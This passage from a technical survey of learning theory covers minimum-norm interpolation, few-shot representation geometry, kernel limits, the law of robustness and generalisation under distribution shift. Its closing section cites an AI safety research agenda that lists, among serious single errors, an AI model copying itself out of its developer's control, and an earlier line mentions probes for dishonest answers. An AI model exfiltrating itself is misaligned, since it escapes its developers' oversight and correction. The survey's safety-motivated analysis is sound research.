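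With n = 100, the theorem requires more than 10³² dimensions, and the guaranteed error is about half of σ². But Barzilai and Shamir also fitted 75 noisy points from a cosine curve, using 2,000 cosines of different frequencies as coordinates, and the ℓ₁ interpolator did much worse than the ℓ₂ and ℓ_∞ ones.

With Gaussian inputs, by contrast, the excess error of the ℓ₁ interpolator is about σ²/ln(d/n) if all variances are equal and the true weight vector has few enough nonzero entries. Kur and Pathak (2026) give a new proof of this in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via The Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. The error shrinks to zero as d/n grows, but slowly. With a thousand times as many dimensions as points, the formula gives about 0.14σ².

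When the variances were equal, the ordinary minimum-norm interpolator missed 90% of the signal. It spreads its weights over all coordinates and cannot benefit when only a few matter, whereas norms with smaller p favour solutions with a few large weights. In a companion paper, Kur and Bizeul (2026) cover values of p between 1 and 2 without requiring Gaussian inputs. For p = 1.5 and a true weight vector with a few nonzero entries, the error vanishes if d is well above n but well below n^1.5. With 10,000 points, d would have to be well above 10,000 and well below a million. As p approaches 2, the upper limit falls to n and the range disappears.

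## From linear predictors to neural networks (2018 onward)

A linear predictor can take the activations of a trained neural network as its input. The probes for dishonest answers work this way, training only a linear classifier and leaving the network unchanged. The results on least squares and margins then apply directly, with d equal to the number of activations, but they do not explain why a handful of labelled examples is so often enough.

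### One to five examples per class

Sorscher, Ganguli and Sompolinsky (2022), in *Neural representational geometry underlies few-shot concept learning*, studied ResNet50, an image network trained to recognise 1,000 kinds of object. They recorded the network's 2,048 final activations for pictures of 1,000 other kinds, such as the coati and the numbat. Their classifier averages the activations for the m training examples of each of two classes, then assigns a new picture to the class with the nearer average. The classifier is linear because its boundary is the plane halfway between the two averages.

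On pairs of new classes, where guessing gives 50%, the classifier was right 92.0% of the time with one example per class and 98.6% with five. With five examples, it reached only 66% on raw pixels and 56% on the activations of an untrained copy of the network, so high-dimensional input is not enough by itself. Picking the right class out of 1,000 would be much harder than choosing between two.

Sorscher and colleagues derive a formula for the error. If the two classes are equally spread out, it depends mainly on three quantities:

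- S is the squared distance between the two class centres, divided by the mean squared distance of a class's examples from their own centre.
- D is the number of directions in which the examples of one class vary. It is the effective rank R₀ of the previous section, computed within the class.
- f is the share of a class's variance that lies along the line joining the two centres.

The error is then approximately the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds

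½S / √(1/(mD) + f·S·(1 + 1/m)).

The first term under the root comes from chance errors in the averages, and the second from variation along the line between the centres. The table uses the illustrative values S = 0.6 and f = 0.02. The larger D is the researchers' estimate for a trained network.

| Examples per class | Error with D = 35 | Error with D = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.5% | 26% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 9.9% |
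| Unlimited | 0.3% | 0.3% |

With S = 0.6, the two centres are closer together than a typical example is to its own centre. More dimensions still help, because the learner only has to tell which centre is nearer, and the random part of the distance from a new example to a training example averages out over many directions. More dimensions hurt nearest-neighbour prediction of an arbitrary Lipschitz function, because the learner then needs training points close to the new input.

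The number of coordinates hardly matters. Keeping 200 randomly chosen activations out of 2,048 multiplies the ratio in the formula by 1/√(1 + 35/200), or about 0.92.

The full formula also accounts for differences in spread between the classes. With few examples, the average of the more spread-out class lies further from everything, including new members of that class, so the classifier picks the compact class too often. When choosing between prairie gentians and plumbagos with one example of each, it recognised 87% of the prairie gentians but only 44% of the plumbagos. This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/m.

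In *A geometric theory of few-shot learning*, Kishida calculates when extra examples stop helping much. The sampling term equals the part of the other term that does not shrink with m at m = 1/(D·S·f), which is between two and three examples for D = 35 in the table. Beyond that point, most of the error comes from variation along the line between the centres, which better averages cannot remove. A linear classifier that accounts for the shape of each class can remove it, but needs enough examples to learn that shape. In Kishida's simulations, the error followed the formula at first and then fell below it, so the formula may be too pessimistic for large m.

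Recent measurements on much larger models also point to f as the main source of error. In *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities*, Avidan, Lee and Sompolinsky (2026) used DINOv3, an image network with 7 billion weights, and estimated the centres of 1,000 classes from many labelled pictures. A nearly identical classifier chose the right class for 85.5% of pictures. They then rotated the examples of each class at random around the class's centre. This kept every class's centre and spread but removed any tendency to vary towards particular centres. Accuracy rose to 100%. In the language model Qwen3-32B, the activations for "cookie" varied mostly towards the centres for a few related words, such as "food" and "delicious".

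Training without labels can make f small even when the total spread stays large. *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning* (2025) bounds the few-shot error using the variance along the line between the centres, whereas earlier bounds used the total variance. *Directional Neural Collapse Explains Few-Shot Transfer in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) explains that the total spread stays large because such training leaves a lot of variation in directions that don't affect the class, such as those that reflect how a picture was cropped.

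Which of these quantities matters most can differ between systems. In *Variation in the geometry of concept manifolds across human visual cortex*, St-Yves, Kay and Naselaris (2024) found from brain scans that accuracy varied between regions mainly because the distance between centres varied. Between the layers of most artificial networks, the number of dimensions mattered more.

These results explain why a few examples can be enough, but they give no guarantee to someone who has only those few, because estimating S, D and f for a new class takes many labelled examples of it.

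### Very wide networks as linear predictors

Training usually changes the activations too. In 2018 Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler showed that a sufficiently wide network can nevertheless behave like a linear predictor. With a standard choice of starting weights, each weight moves so little during training that a first-order approximation stays accurate:

output ≈ starting output + (change in weights)·(derivatives of the output at the start).

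The list of derivatives depends on the input but not on the labels. The network is therefore a linear predictor with this list as its input. Gradient descent on squared error finds the shortest change in weights that fits the data, so the calculations for minimum-norm interpolators apply, including those for benign overfitting. The product of the lists for two inputs is called the *neural tangent kernel*. Methods that use the data only through such products are called *kernel methods*.

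Kernel methods have the weakness that they cannot adapt their features to the task. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in 100 dimensions, and the kernel depends only on the angle between two inputs. The learned predictor is then a combination of n functions, one for each training input. Two functions are perpendicular if their product averages to zero over the sphere. The sphere has 5,049 quadratic functions that are perpendicular to each other and to every polynomial of lower degree. On average over these quadratics, a combination of n functions can capture at most a share n/5,049 of a quadratic's squared size, for the same reason that n training inputs capture only a share n/d of a weight vector in d dimensions.

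Because the kernel has no preferred direction, this average applies to each quadratic of the form x₁x₂. With 500 training points, a kernel method captures at most 10% of such a function, even without noise. There are 171,600 corresponding cubic functions, so the limit for x₁x₂x₃ is 0.3%.

In general the number of such functions of degree k is about dᵏ/k!. Behrooz Ghorbani, Song Mei and colleagues proved in 2019 that in high dimensions this count determines what kernel methods learn. If n is well above dᵏ and well below dᵏ⁺¹, kernel methods recover the best polynomial approximation of degree k and essentially nothing beyond it. Mei and others later extended the result to further input distributions and to networks with random, fixed hidden layers. For fixed k, the required n grows as a power of d, which is slower than the exponential growth for arbitrary Lipschitz functions. But this requirement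 applies even to a function as simple as a product of three coordinates.

### Finding the relevant directions

A network that trains its hidden layer can do better when the answer depends on only a few directions. Suppose the correct answer is (u·x)³, where u is an unknown unit vector and the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 10 in 100 dimensions, so each coordinate has variance 1. About 40% of this function's squared size is cubic in the strict sense above. With 5,000 training points, a kernel method captures at most 3% of that part.

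The first gradient step moves a hidden unit's weights roughly along the average of y·x over the training points. This average has an expected value of about 3u, and its sampling error has a squared length of about 15d/n. For 5,000 points that is 0.3, so the average points to within about 10 degrees of u. Once the hidden units point along u, the remaining problem is one-dimensional. The number of points needed to find the direction grows with d instead of d³.

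This shortcut depends on the target. For (u·x)², the contributions of x and −x cancel, so the average of y·x contains no information about u. In 2021, Gérard Ben Arous, Reza Gheissari and Aukosh Jagannath analysed targets that depend on one direction. They showed that if the target has no component of degree below k, with k at least 3, stochastic gradient descent from a random start needs about dᵏ⁻¹ points, only a factor of d fewer than a kernel method needs.

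### What Barron-type classes promise

Choosing features after seeing the task can also reduce the number needed. In *A result relating convex n-widths to covering numbers*, which dates from the 1990s but appeared online much later, Baxter and Bartlett (2025) study features fixed in advance. At least 1/εᵈ such features are needed to approximate to within ε every function on the d-dimensional unit cube with a bounded first derivative.

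They also consider networks with one hidden layer whose output weights have absolute values that sum to at most 1. If each hidden unit depends smoothly on k numbers, a net of about (1/ε)ᵏ units serves as a fixed list of features for all these networks. When each unit has 100 weights and an offset, and ε = 0.1, the list has 10¹⁰¹ entries. If we instead choose the units for one particular network, 100 units are enough by Maurey's sampling argument.

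In 1993 Andrew Barron found a large class of functions to which this argument applies. A function can be written as a sum of waves using a Fourier transform. Barron's constant C is the total of the waves' amplitudes, each multiplied by its frequency. If C is finite, a network with h hidden units can approximate the function on a ball of radius r with root-mean-square error at most 2rC/√h. For rC = 1 and an error of 0.1, 400 units are enough in any dimension. Barron also proved that a list of features fixed in advance can match this accuracy for the whole class only if its length grows exponentially with d.

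However, C can itself grow exponentially with the dimension. An example is the set of functions with upward and downward bumps in N = mᵈ cells, which showed that the curse is unavoidable for Lipschitz targets. Adding N smooth bumps with random signs makes the typical amplitude of each wave about √N times that of a single bump. If the bumps become lower as they become narrower, so that their slope stays fixed, C grows like √N. The number of hidden units that the bound requires grows like C², and therefore like mᵈ. Barron's theorem replaces dimension with a norm, much as margin bounds do, and it helps only when the norm is moderate.

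In *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, Schavemaker (2025) challenges the promise on other grounds. Classical approximation errors fall like h^(−s/d) for functions with s derivatives in d dimensions, so one would expect an error of h^(−1/2) in every dimension from functions with d/2 derivatives. Barron functions need not have that many ordinary derivatives, but Schavemaker proves that they all have a different kind of smoothness, defined with the same families of polynomials on the sphere that limit kernel methods.

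The approximation theorem still holds. Schavemaker disputes only the interpretation that Barron's functions are rough and yet easy to approximate, and the bump example supports this objection. The theorem does not establish whether gradient descent will find the good hidden units, or how many training points that would take.

### The law of robustness

If a network has enough weights to fit noisy labels exactly, can it also have a small Lipschitz constant? Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke answered this in 2021 with their *law of robustness*. Suppose that a predictor with p parameters fits n noisy points in d dimensions, with a mean squared training error at least β below the noise variance. Up to logarithms and a constant factor, its Lipschitz constant L is then at least

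β·√(nd/p).

About n parameters are enough to fit n labels, but fitting them smoothly takes about nd.

The proof uses a net of predictors. Each label is the correct answer plus a noise term zᵢ, and labels and predictions lie between −1 and 1. Expanding the squared training error shows that a predictor f can have error β below the noise variance only if the average of zᵢ·f(xᵢ) is at least about β/2, so f must correlate with the noise.

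For a predictor chosen before seeing the data, this is very unlikely. The theorem assumes *isoperimetry*, a property of Gaussian inputs and of inputs spread evenly over a sphere. Under this assumption, if inputs have length about 1, every function with Lipschitz constant L stays within roughly L/√d of its mean on most inputs. A constant function cannot fit the noise, and the small deviations from the mean rarely match it. The average of zᵢ·f(xᵢ) is typically of size L/√(nd), and the probability that it reaches β/2 is about e^(−c·ndβ²/L²), where c is a constant.

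The union bound extends this to a whole class. For predictors with p parameters, the logarithm of the net's size is about p, up to a logarithmic factor. Some member of the net can therefore fit the noise only if p is at least of order ndβ²/L², and solving for L gives the law.

For a linear predictor, p equals d, so the law gives a Lipschitz constant of at least order β√n. This agrees with the earlier calculation for nearly perpendicular inputs of length 1, where fitting noise of size σ requires a weight vector of length about σ√n. Adding coordinates to a linear predictor does not lower this bound, because p and d rise together. In a nonlinear network, p can increase while d stays fixed, which does lower the bound.

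For a yes-or-no question about the 1.28 million training images of ImageNet, with d = 150,528 and β = 0.2, a network with 25 million parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of at least 18, ignoring constants and logarithms. Lowering that bound to 1 takes about 8 billion parameters. But photographs are not spread out like Gaussian noise. If the relevant dimension is 43, the highest estimate of their intrinsic dimension, about 2 million parameters are enough to lower the bound to 1.

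*A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (Peter, 2026) gives explicit constants for the law. With these constants and a modest allowance for the logarithm, the figure of 18 falls to about 0.01, which is no restriction. The law is informative about how smoothness depends on n, d and p, but not about any particular network of this size.

Two of its assumptions are essential. The parameters must lie in a bounded range and have a limited effect on the output, since otherwise a single parameter with unlimited digits could store all the labels. The inputs must also concentrate as described. Wu, Huang and Zhang showed in 2023 that for arbitrary bounded inputs, the same kind of argument gives only β√(n/p), without the factor d.

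Peter's extension weakens the second assumption by allowing distributions with heavier tails than a Gaussian, such as those with independent Laplace coordinates. The law holds with the same constants as long as p times the logarithmic factor is at most 61n. For the broad family of *log-concave* distributions, the bound is weaker by a further factor of √(log d), which the proof of the Kannan–Lovász–Simonovits conjecture announced in 2026 removes.

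The limit of 61n parameters is awkward because smooth fits become possible only near nd parameters, which is far higher when d is large. Peter proves a weaker bound beyond the limit, but it rules out a Lipschitz constant of order 1 only up to about n√d parameters. The weaker bound is tight for some of the new distributions, though Peter's construction needs hundreds of millions of times n parameters.

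A network with nd parameters isn't necessarily smooth. In a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues, networks with random, fixed hidden layers stayed sensitive to small changes in the input however many parameters they had, but some networks in the tangent-kernel regime became robust at about nd parameters.

### Where gradient descent can settle

The law applies to every predictor in a class, but another line of work considers only those where gradient descent can settle. Near a minimum in one dimension, the training loss looks like ½λθ², where θ is the distance from the minimum and λ the curvature. Each update with step size η multiplies θ by 1 − ηλ, so θ shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. With η = 0.4, gradient descent cannot settle at a minimum with curvature above 5.

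For networks with one hidden layer of *ReLU* units, low curvature limits a weighted sum of the units' sizes. A ReLU unit outputs zero until w·x exceeds a threshold, then rises linearly. Its weight in the sum grows with the square of the share of training inputs on which it is active. A unit active on 1% of the inputs has at most 1/2,500 the weight of one active on half of them, so low curvature hardly restricts units that are active on only a few training points.

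Such units can memorise noise when many inputs lie near the edge of the data. In a 50-dimensional ball of radius 1, more than 99% of the volume is within 0.1 of the surface, and a plane can cut off a small cap containing a few training points. Tongtong Liang and colleagues proved in 2025 that stable minima therefore suffer from the curse of dimensionality when the inputs are uniform on a ball.

In a successor paper, Liang, Cloninger and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability*, vary how close the inputs lie to the surface. Let the share of inputs within distance t of it be tᵃ, where a = 1 roughly describes the uniform ball. For the class of networks with a bounded weighted sum, no method of estimating average error from n points can guarantee an accuracy better than order

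n^(−2a/(d − 1 + 2a)).

With a = 1 and d = 50, halving this takes about 47 million times as much data. A larger a puts more of the inputs near the centre and improves the exponent. As a approaches 0, all inputs move to the sphere, where each training point lies in a cap that contains no other training point. A network with n hidden units can then fit any labels between −1 and 1 with curvature of at most 1 + 3/n. Gradient descent can remain at this solution with any step size up to almost 2, so stability does not prevent the network from memorising noise.

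If the inputs lie in several balls of dimension d₀ inside the larger space, the exponent no longer depends on d, and the gap for every sufficiently flat network shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/(2d₀+4)), up to logarithmic factors. Within such a ball, only the part of a unit's weight vector that lies in the ball's own directions matters, so there are far fewer ways to cut off small groups of points. The bound is still weak, because halving it takes 64 times as much data even when the data lie on lines (d₀ = 1), and its constant may depend on d.

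The experiments show a much stronger effect. Liang and colleagues trained networks with 1,000 hidden units on labels with noise of variance 1. For inputs on a sphere in 50 dimensions, the final squared distance from the correct answers was 1.02, so the network had fitted essentially all the noise. For inputs on 20 lines in the same space, the distance was 0.07. On the sphere, most units were active on less than 10% of the data, while on the lines, many were active on 10% to 40%. With handwritten digits from MNIST as inputs, gradient descent fitted little of the noise for tens of thousands of steps, but with Gaussian inputs it fitted the noise quickly.

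These errors compare predictions with the correct answers at the training inputs, so they measure resistance to noise rather than accuracy on new inputs. The theory covers only networks with one hidden layer.

### Pointwise dimension

For deeper networks, Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, give each trained network its own measure of complexity. As in PAC-Bayes bounds, one first chooses a distribution P over predictors without looking at the data. The *pointwise dimension* of a predictor at scale ε is ln(1/q), where q is the probability that P assigns to all predictors within distance ε of it. With high probability, every predictor has a gap of at most a constant times

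ε + √(pointwise dimension/n),

plus a small term for the confidence level, and one may choose the best ε for each predictor.

If P is uniform on a ball of weight vectors in d dimensions and we measure distance between the vectors, a smaller ball inside it with ε times the radius has a share εᵈ of the volume. The pointwise dimension is then d·ln(1/ε), about the same as the metric entropy. Li and Xu instead measure distance by how much the losses of two predictors differ on data. Changes to the weights that hardly affect the losses then add little distance, so q can be far larger.

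For fully connected networks, they bound the pointwise dimension by a sum over the layers. Each layer contributes its number of inputs plus its number of outputs, multiplied by the effective number of directions its input activations occupy. For three layers with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs each, whose input activations occupy about 10 directions, the sum is 3 × 2,000 × 10 = 60,000, compared with 3 million weights. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a gap of 0.1 then takes 6 million training points instead of 300 million, which is still far from learning with few points.

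In Li and Xu's experiments, the sum fell as networks became larger, because the activations occupied fewer directions. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 photographs, the effective number of directions was close to zero in most layers. Training compressed the activations, and stochastic gradient descent with momentum tended to find solutions with a low sum. The lower sum in larger networks fits the observation that they often predict better, which a count of weights cannot explain.

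The theorem does not directly cover these measurements, because its bound uses distances that depend partly on the unknown distribution of new inputs. The bound can be computed from the training data alone only if the directions that matter for the activations are the same, up to a certain precision, for training inputs and new inputs. Li and Xu leave open whether natural assumptions on the activations imply this. The condition is important for the same reason that undetermined directions are important for a linear predictor. If new inputs produce activations in directions absent from the training set, a low count on the training set is misleading.

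### Linear regression as a model of networks

Many researchers use linear regression to reason about neural networks, even though networks are useful because they are not linear. This approach works well for some questions. The formulas for linear regression reproduce double descent and show how fitting noise can be harmless, and very wide networks follow its equations.

The blog post *On the surprising effectiveness of linear regression as a toy model* offers a reason why this might extend to ordinary networks. It assumes that a network splits its work into many features, each in its own low-dimensional space, and that within each space the data and the correct answer are nearly linear over short distances. It also assumes that many changes to the weights affect only a small group of similar inputs. Learning then consists largely of small linear regressions, one for each group. The first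 assumption is necessary because the training points in a high-dimensional space are too far apart to count as similar.

The post's author has little confidence in this account and calls for ways to test it. If it is right, a network would be more like a collection of different regressions at different levels of detail than a single regression. The argument also takes the features as given, as linear regression with fixed inputs does, so it doesn't explain how a network finds them. The example of (u·x)³ shows that finding them can reduce the number of training points needed from order d³ to order d.

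Another difference is that a typical linear interpolator predicts poorly when n is well below d, so good prediction depends on gradient descent's bias toward short weight vectors. In several experiments since 2019, by contrast, networks with weights picked at random from those that fit the training data predicted well.

Yoshida, Ishikawa and Imaizumi (2025), in *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry*, offer an explanation for labels without noise. They assume that some setting of the parameters gives the correct answer everywhere. Usually many settings do, and together they form a set with a dimension of its own. Almost every setting that fits the training data is then exactly right on all inputs once n reaches

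(number of parameters) − (dimension of the set of correct settings) + 1.

In linear regression only one weight vector is correct, so the set of correct weight vectors has dimension 0 and the formula gives d + 1 points. Another example is a model that multiplies a single number x by q adjustable factors, where the correct answer is 6x. Any factors whose product is 6 are correct, and they form a set of dimension q − 1. Two training points are therefore enough, however many factors the model has.

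The theorem requires smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU units, and it does not cover noisy labels. Within those limits, it shows that the number of parameters can be a poor guide to the number of data points a nonlinear model needs, even if training does not favor any of the solutions that fit the data.

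## Inputs unlike the training data (2021 onward)

A net over the inputs gives a guarantee for every input in the covered set, but its size grows exponentially with the dimension. The arguments that avoid this growth, which use a cover of the predictors, a margin bound or an exact calculation for the minimum-norm interpolator, apply only to the average error on inputs from the training distribution.

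When a model is used on inputs from a different distribution than its training data, its average error may differ from its average error on inputs like the training ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats this difference as an extra term, separate from the generalisation gap. More training data of the same kind shrinks the gap but may not shrink the extra term.

### A feature that never varied

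Suppose each input has two features. The first is +1 or −1 with equal probability and is the correct answer, so w\* = (1, 0). The second is always 0 during training. The weight vector (1, 3) then gives the correct answer on every training input. Its average error on new inputs from the same source is also zero, because their second feature is always 0 too.

If the second feature is always 1 when the model is used, every prediction is off by 3. If the second feature always equals −x₁, the output is x₁ − 3x₁ = −2x₁, which has the wrong sign on every input.

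When n is below d, some directions are also undetermined, but a larger sample can help. Here, more training points from the same source would not help, because they would all have 0 as their second feature.

The shortest weight vector that fits is (1, 0), so gradient descent from zero avoids this mistake, but it can still make a similar one. Suppose the second feature is always twice the first during training. The shortest weight vector that fits is then (0.2, 0.4), which relies mainly on the second feature because that feature is larger. If the second feature becomes minus twice the first, the output is −0.6x₁, and the sign is again wrong every time.

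### Which shifts a minimum-norm interpolator survives

With many dimensions and noisy labels, the damage depends on where the new inputs vary. According to *Is sophistication a panacea?* (2026), Tripuraneni and colleagues found in 2021 that some benefits of overparameterisation carry over to shifted inputs. In their theory, n and d grow at the same rate, and a shift hurts if it raises the total variance of the inputs and helps if it lowers it.

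*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) showed that the total can be misleading. In its bounds, a shift multiplies the noise error from each direction by the ratio of that direction's variance in use to its variance in training.

The earlier example of harmless overfitting, with five signal directions of variance 1 and 100,000 junk directions of variance 0.00001, shows the consequences. The signal directions contributed nearly all of its small excess error. With the same trained predictor and different new inputs, the error changes as follows:

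| Inputs in use | Excess error |
|---|---|
| As in training | 0.005 |
| Signal variance doubled | 0.011 |
| Junk variance multiplied by 10 | 0.006 |
| Junk variance raised to 1 in every direction | 9.5 |

In the last row the predictor does far worse than always predicting 0, which has an excess error of 1. The correct answer does not depend on the junk, but the interpolator's prediction does, because its junk weights fit the noise in the training labels. The squares of these weights add up to about 9.5, which did no harm while the junk variance was tiny.

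Lowering the signal variance by 10% while doubling the junk variance raises the total variance from 6 to 6.5 but slightly reduces the error. Spreading the same junk variance over more directions makes the interpolator more tolerant of increased variance in those directions, but not in the signal directions.

When d is only slightly above n, most of the error comes from absorbed noise, so a shift in the inputs can have a different effect than it does at larger d. In one simulation, Mallinar and colleagues used 60 training points and ten signal directions, then doubled the signal variance and cut the junk variance to a tenth. This lowered the error for d just above 60 and raised it for much larger d.

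Linear interpolators fitted to two-class versions of CIFAR-10 became more accurate when the test images were blurred, which removes variance from the minor directions. They became less accurate when random noise was added to the pixels, which adds variance to those directions. Three-layer neural networks trained on synthetic data behaved like the linear interpolator when the input dimension exceeded n. When the input dimension did not exceed n, both kinds of shift increased the error, however wide the network was.

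The theory of Mallinar and colleagues assumes that training inputs and new inputs are uncorrelated along the same set of directions. Tang, Wu and colleagues removed this assumption in *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (2024). They proved that overfitting stays benign if the variance in the major directions grows by at most a constant factor and the overall variance in the minor directions stays about the same or falls. How the new inputs divide their variance among the minor directions matters much less. In the example, moving all the new inputs' junk variance into a single junk direction, picked without looking at the training data, would leave the average error from absorbed noise unchanged, because no junk direction has a large weight.

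Ridge regression can do badly if the new inputs vary a lot in the minor directions. Tang and colleagues give a case where its excess error is at least of order 1/√n, whatever the penalty. In the same case, *principal component regression* achieves an excess error of order 1/n. It uses half the data to find the few directions in which the inputs vary most, fits a least-squares predictor in those directions with the other half, and gives the remaining directions zero weight.

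For the last row of the table, a similar calculation gives principal component regression an error of about 0.03. Ridge regression could reach about 0.06, but only with a penalty of around 20, and someone who chose the penalty by testing on inputs like the training ones would use almost none. Principal component regression succeeds because the correct answer depends only on the major directions. If the answer also depended on minor directions, the training data would contain too little information about them for either method.

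A few labelled inputs from the new source can help. Kim, Kim and Park (2025), in *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression*, first fit a minimum-norm interpolator to the old data, then pick the interpolator of the new data closest to it. The new data determine the weights as far as they can, and the old data determine the rest.

Suppose the new data are the 100 points of the earlier example with 1,000 equally important dimensions, where the excess error was 0.91. By the formula of Kim and colleagues, adding 500 old points with the same true weight vector lowers the error to 0.55. If the old and new weight vectors instead differ by a vector as long as w\* itself, adding the old points raises the error to 1.00, which is worse than using the new data alone.

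That last case is not covariate shift, because the correct answer for a given input has changed. *Is sophistication a panacea?*, which concerns financial forecasting, argues that such changes deserve at least as much study as covariate shift. They can greatly increase the prediction error in a direction of high variance, because a wrong weight there adds its squared error times the variance. Li and Sonthalia (2026) study inputs with one dominant direction in *Risk Phase Transitions in Spiked Regression*. If the answer's dependence on that direction changes after training, and the direction's relative variance grows along with d/n, the interpolator's error grows without limit.

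### Predictors that use few features

These results assume that the true relationship is linear and that the model is fitted by a particular method. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) seek a guarantee for any classifier that makes no errors on the training data. They start with a network that learns to tell cats from dogs using photos in which the top-left pixel always happens to be red. Classical theory does not rule out a network that swaps its answers whenever that pixel is yellow.

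They compare this to a riddle that the philosopher Nelson Goodman posed in 1946. In their version, an object is "grue" if it is green until 2030 and blue thereafter. Every emerald seen so far supports "emeralds are grue" and "emeralds are green" equally. Preferring the simpler rule doesn't decide between them, because people who grew up with "grue" as a basic word would find "green" more complicated.

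Their first theorem covers kinds of input that were in the training data but are more frequent in use. For each set of inputs with probability at least α in use, the set's probability in training is divided by its probability in use, and r is the smallest of these ratios. If night-time photos make up 2% of the training photos and 20% of those in use, and nothing else changes, r is 0.1 for α = 0.1.

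A classifier with error α or more in use must then have error at least rα in training. So it is enough to apply the theorem of Blumer and colleagues with rα in place of α, which requires

n ≥ C·(V/(rα))·log(1/(δrα))

training points, where V is the VC dimension, δ the permitted probability of failure and C a constant. For the night-time photos, this is somewhat more than ten times the usual number.

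The theorem gives no guarantee in the yellow-pixel example. Photos with a yellow top-left pixel have probability 0 in training and 1 in use, so r = 0 and no number of training points is enough for the theorem to apply. Older bounds, which Shai Ben-David and colleagues began developing in 2006, depend on how well classifiers in the class can distinguish training inputs from new ones. They fail here too, because the top-left pixel alone distinguishes the two perfectly.

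Aaronson and colleagues therefore restrict the class to classifiers that use at most k of the d features, and assume that the correct answer also uses at most k. Their main theorem requires

n ≥ C·((V + k·log d)/α)·log(1/(δα))

training points, where V is now the VC dimension of the classifiers on a fixed set of k features. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier without training errors then has error at most α on new inputs. This holds for *every* new distribution that agrees with the training distribution on the features used by the classifier or by the correct answer. The other features may change in any way.

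The proof is short. There are at most dᵏ ways to choose the features, and combining that many classes adds only a multiple of k·log d to the VC dimension. Whether the classifier errs on an input depends only on the features the classifier uses and those that determine the correct answer. If the joint distribution of those features stays the same, so does the error.

Counting labellings directly gives about 2,600 training points for linear classifiers with an offset that use 5 of 8,192 features, with α = 0.1 and 95% confidence. If the classifiers may use all the features, the same method gives more than 1.6 million.

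A predictor can fail even when the features that determine the correct answer keep the same distribution, as the weight vector (1, 3) showed. The correct answer used only the first feature, but the predictor also used the second. Limiting predictors to one feature excludes (1, 3), but not the predictor x₂/2 in the example where x₂ was always 2x₁ during training. That predictor fits the training data perfectly, yet it is always wrong once x₂ becomes −2x₁. The theorem gives no guarantee in this case because the *joint* distribution of the two features has changed, even though each feature on its own has the same distribution as before.

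For approximate agreement, the required n grows roughly like 1/r, with the ratio r now computed only on the relevant features. With noisy labels, the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the best classifier in the class errs on 5% of inputs both in training and in use, and the relevant features have the same distribution in both. The bound on the error in use is then 15% plus α, however much data one has. If r is instead 0.5, the bound is 30% plus α.

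### Few directions instead of few features

Counting features makes sense only if each feature is meaningful. In a neural network's activations, a meaningful quantity may be spread over many coordinates, and rotating the coordinates changes how many a predictor uses. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to classifiers that depend on k *linear combinations* of the features. The training and new inputs must then match on the space, of at most 2k dimensions, spanned by the combinations that the classifier and the correct answer use.

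A linear classifier uses only one combination, ŵ·x. If the correct answer is the sign of w\*·x, the condition requires only that the joint distribution of ŵ·x and w\*·x stay the same. The inputs may change arbitrarily in the remaining d − 2 dimensions. But the theorem doesn't reduce the number of training points needed here, because the class contains all linear classifiers and its VC dimension is still about d.

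For other classifiers, the function applied to the combinations must not be too flexible. Aaronson and colleagues give the example of a fixed function of w·x that alternates between 0 and 1 on successive intervals of length 1. Only the direction of w can vary, but a precise enough choice can give any labels to the points at distances 2, 4, 8 and so on along a line, so the VC dimension is infinite. For functions built from a fixed number of polynomial inequalities, including ReLU networks, they prove a bound that grows only linearly with d.

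### What a user would have to check

The theorem's condition nearly assumes its conclusion, since a classifier's error obviously stays the same if everything that determines it does. The theorem is useful because it identifies what has to stay the same, part of which a user can check.

The features that the fitted classifier uses are known, and comparing their distribution in training and in use takes only unlabelled inputs, but the features that determine the correct answer are usually unknown. Even if they were known, the comparison would have to cover both sets jointly, up to 2k features in all. With k = 5 and each feature divided into ten bands, there are up to 10¹⁰ combinations to compare, so the curse of dimensionality returns. The user must also have reason to believe that the correct answer for each input hasn't changed.

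Aaronson and colleagues tried the idea on US census data from 2024. They trained logistic classifiers on people in California to predict who earns more than $50,000, and tested them on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, and a penalty on the sum of the weights' absolute values controlled how many of them each classifier used. The accuracies below give equal weight to both income groups.

| Columns used | California, held-out people | Texas |
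|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 311 | 87.7% | 86.5% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Anyone testing only on Californians would have seen no harm in using all the columns. The training set had about 65,000 points, far more than the number of columns, so a shortage of data relative to dimension does not explain the drop in Texas.

The experiment supports sparsity only loosely. Aaronson and colleagues compared each column's distribution separately and did not know which columns determine income, so they could not check the condition of their theorem. The number of columns hardly changes between the last two rows, but accuracy in Texas falls by more than five points. The penalty also keeps the weights small, which may matter as much as the number of columns.

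### When one error is too many

For many uses, a small average error with occasional retraining is good enough. In *low stakes alignment* (2021), Paul Christiano argues that if no single decision matters much, developers can train on the decisions that actually arise and need only a reasonable amount of data. When the inputs change, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining corrects it before anything irreversible happens.

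AI safety researchers worry about cases where this doesn't hold. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), starts from the fact that infinitely many functions agree on the training data and differ elsewhere. Retraining on new data keeps the average error low, but "single errors could still occur". Some proposed methods for supervising AI systems are likewise meant to ensure honest behaviour in all but a small fraction of cases. The agenda's examples of serious errors include a medical system that recommends a hundredfold overdose and an AI model that copies itself out of its developer's control.

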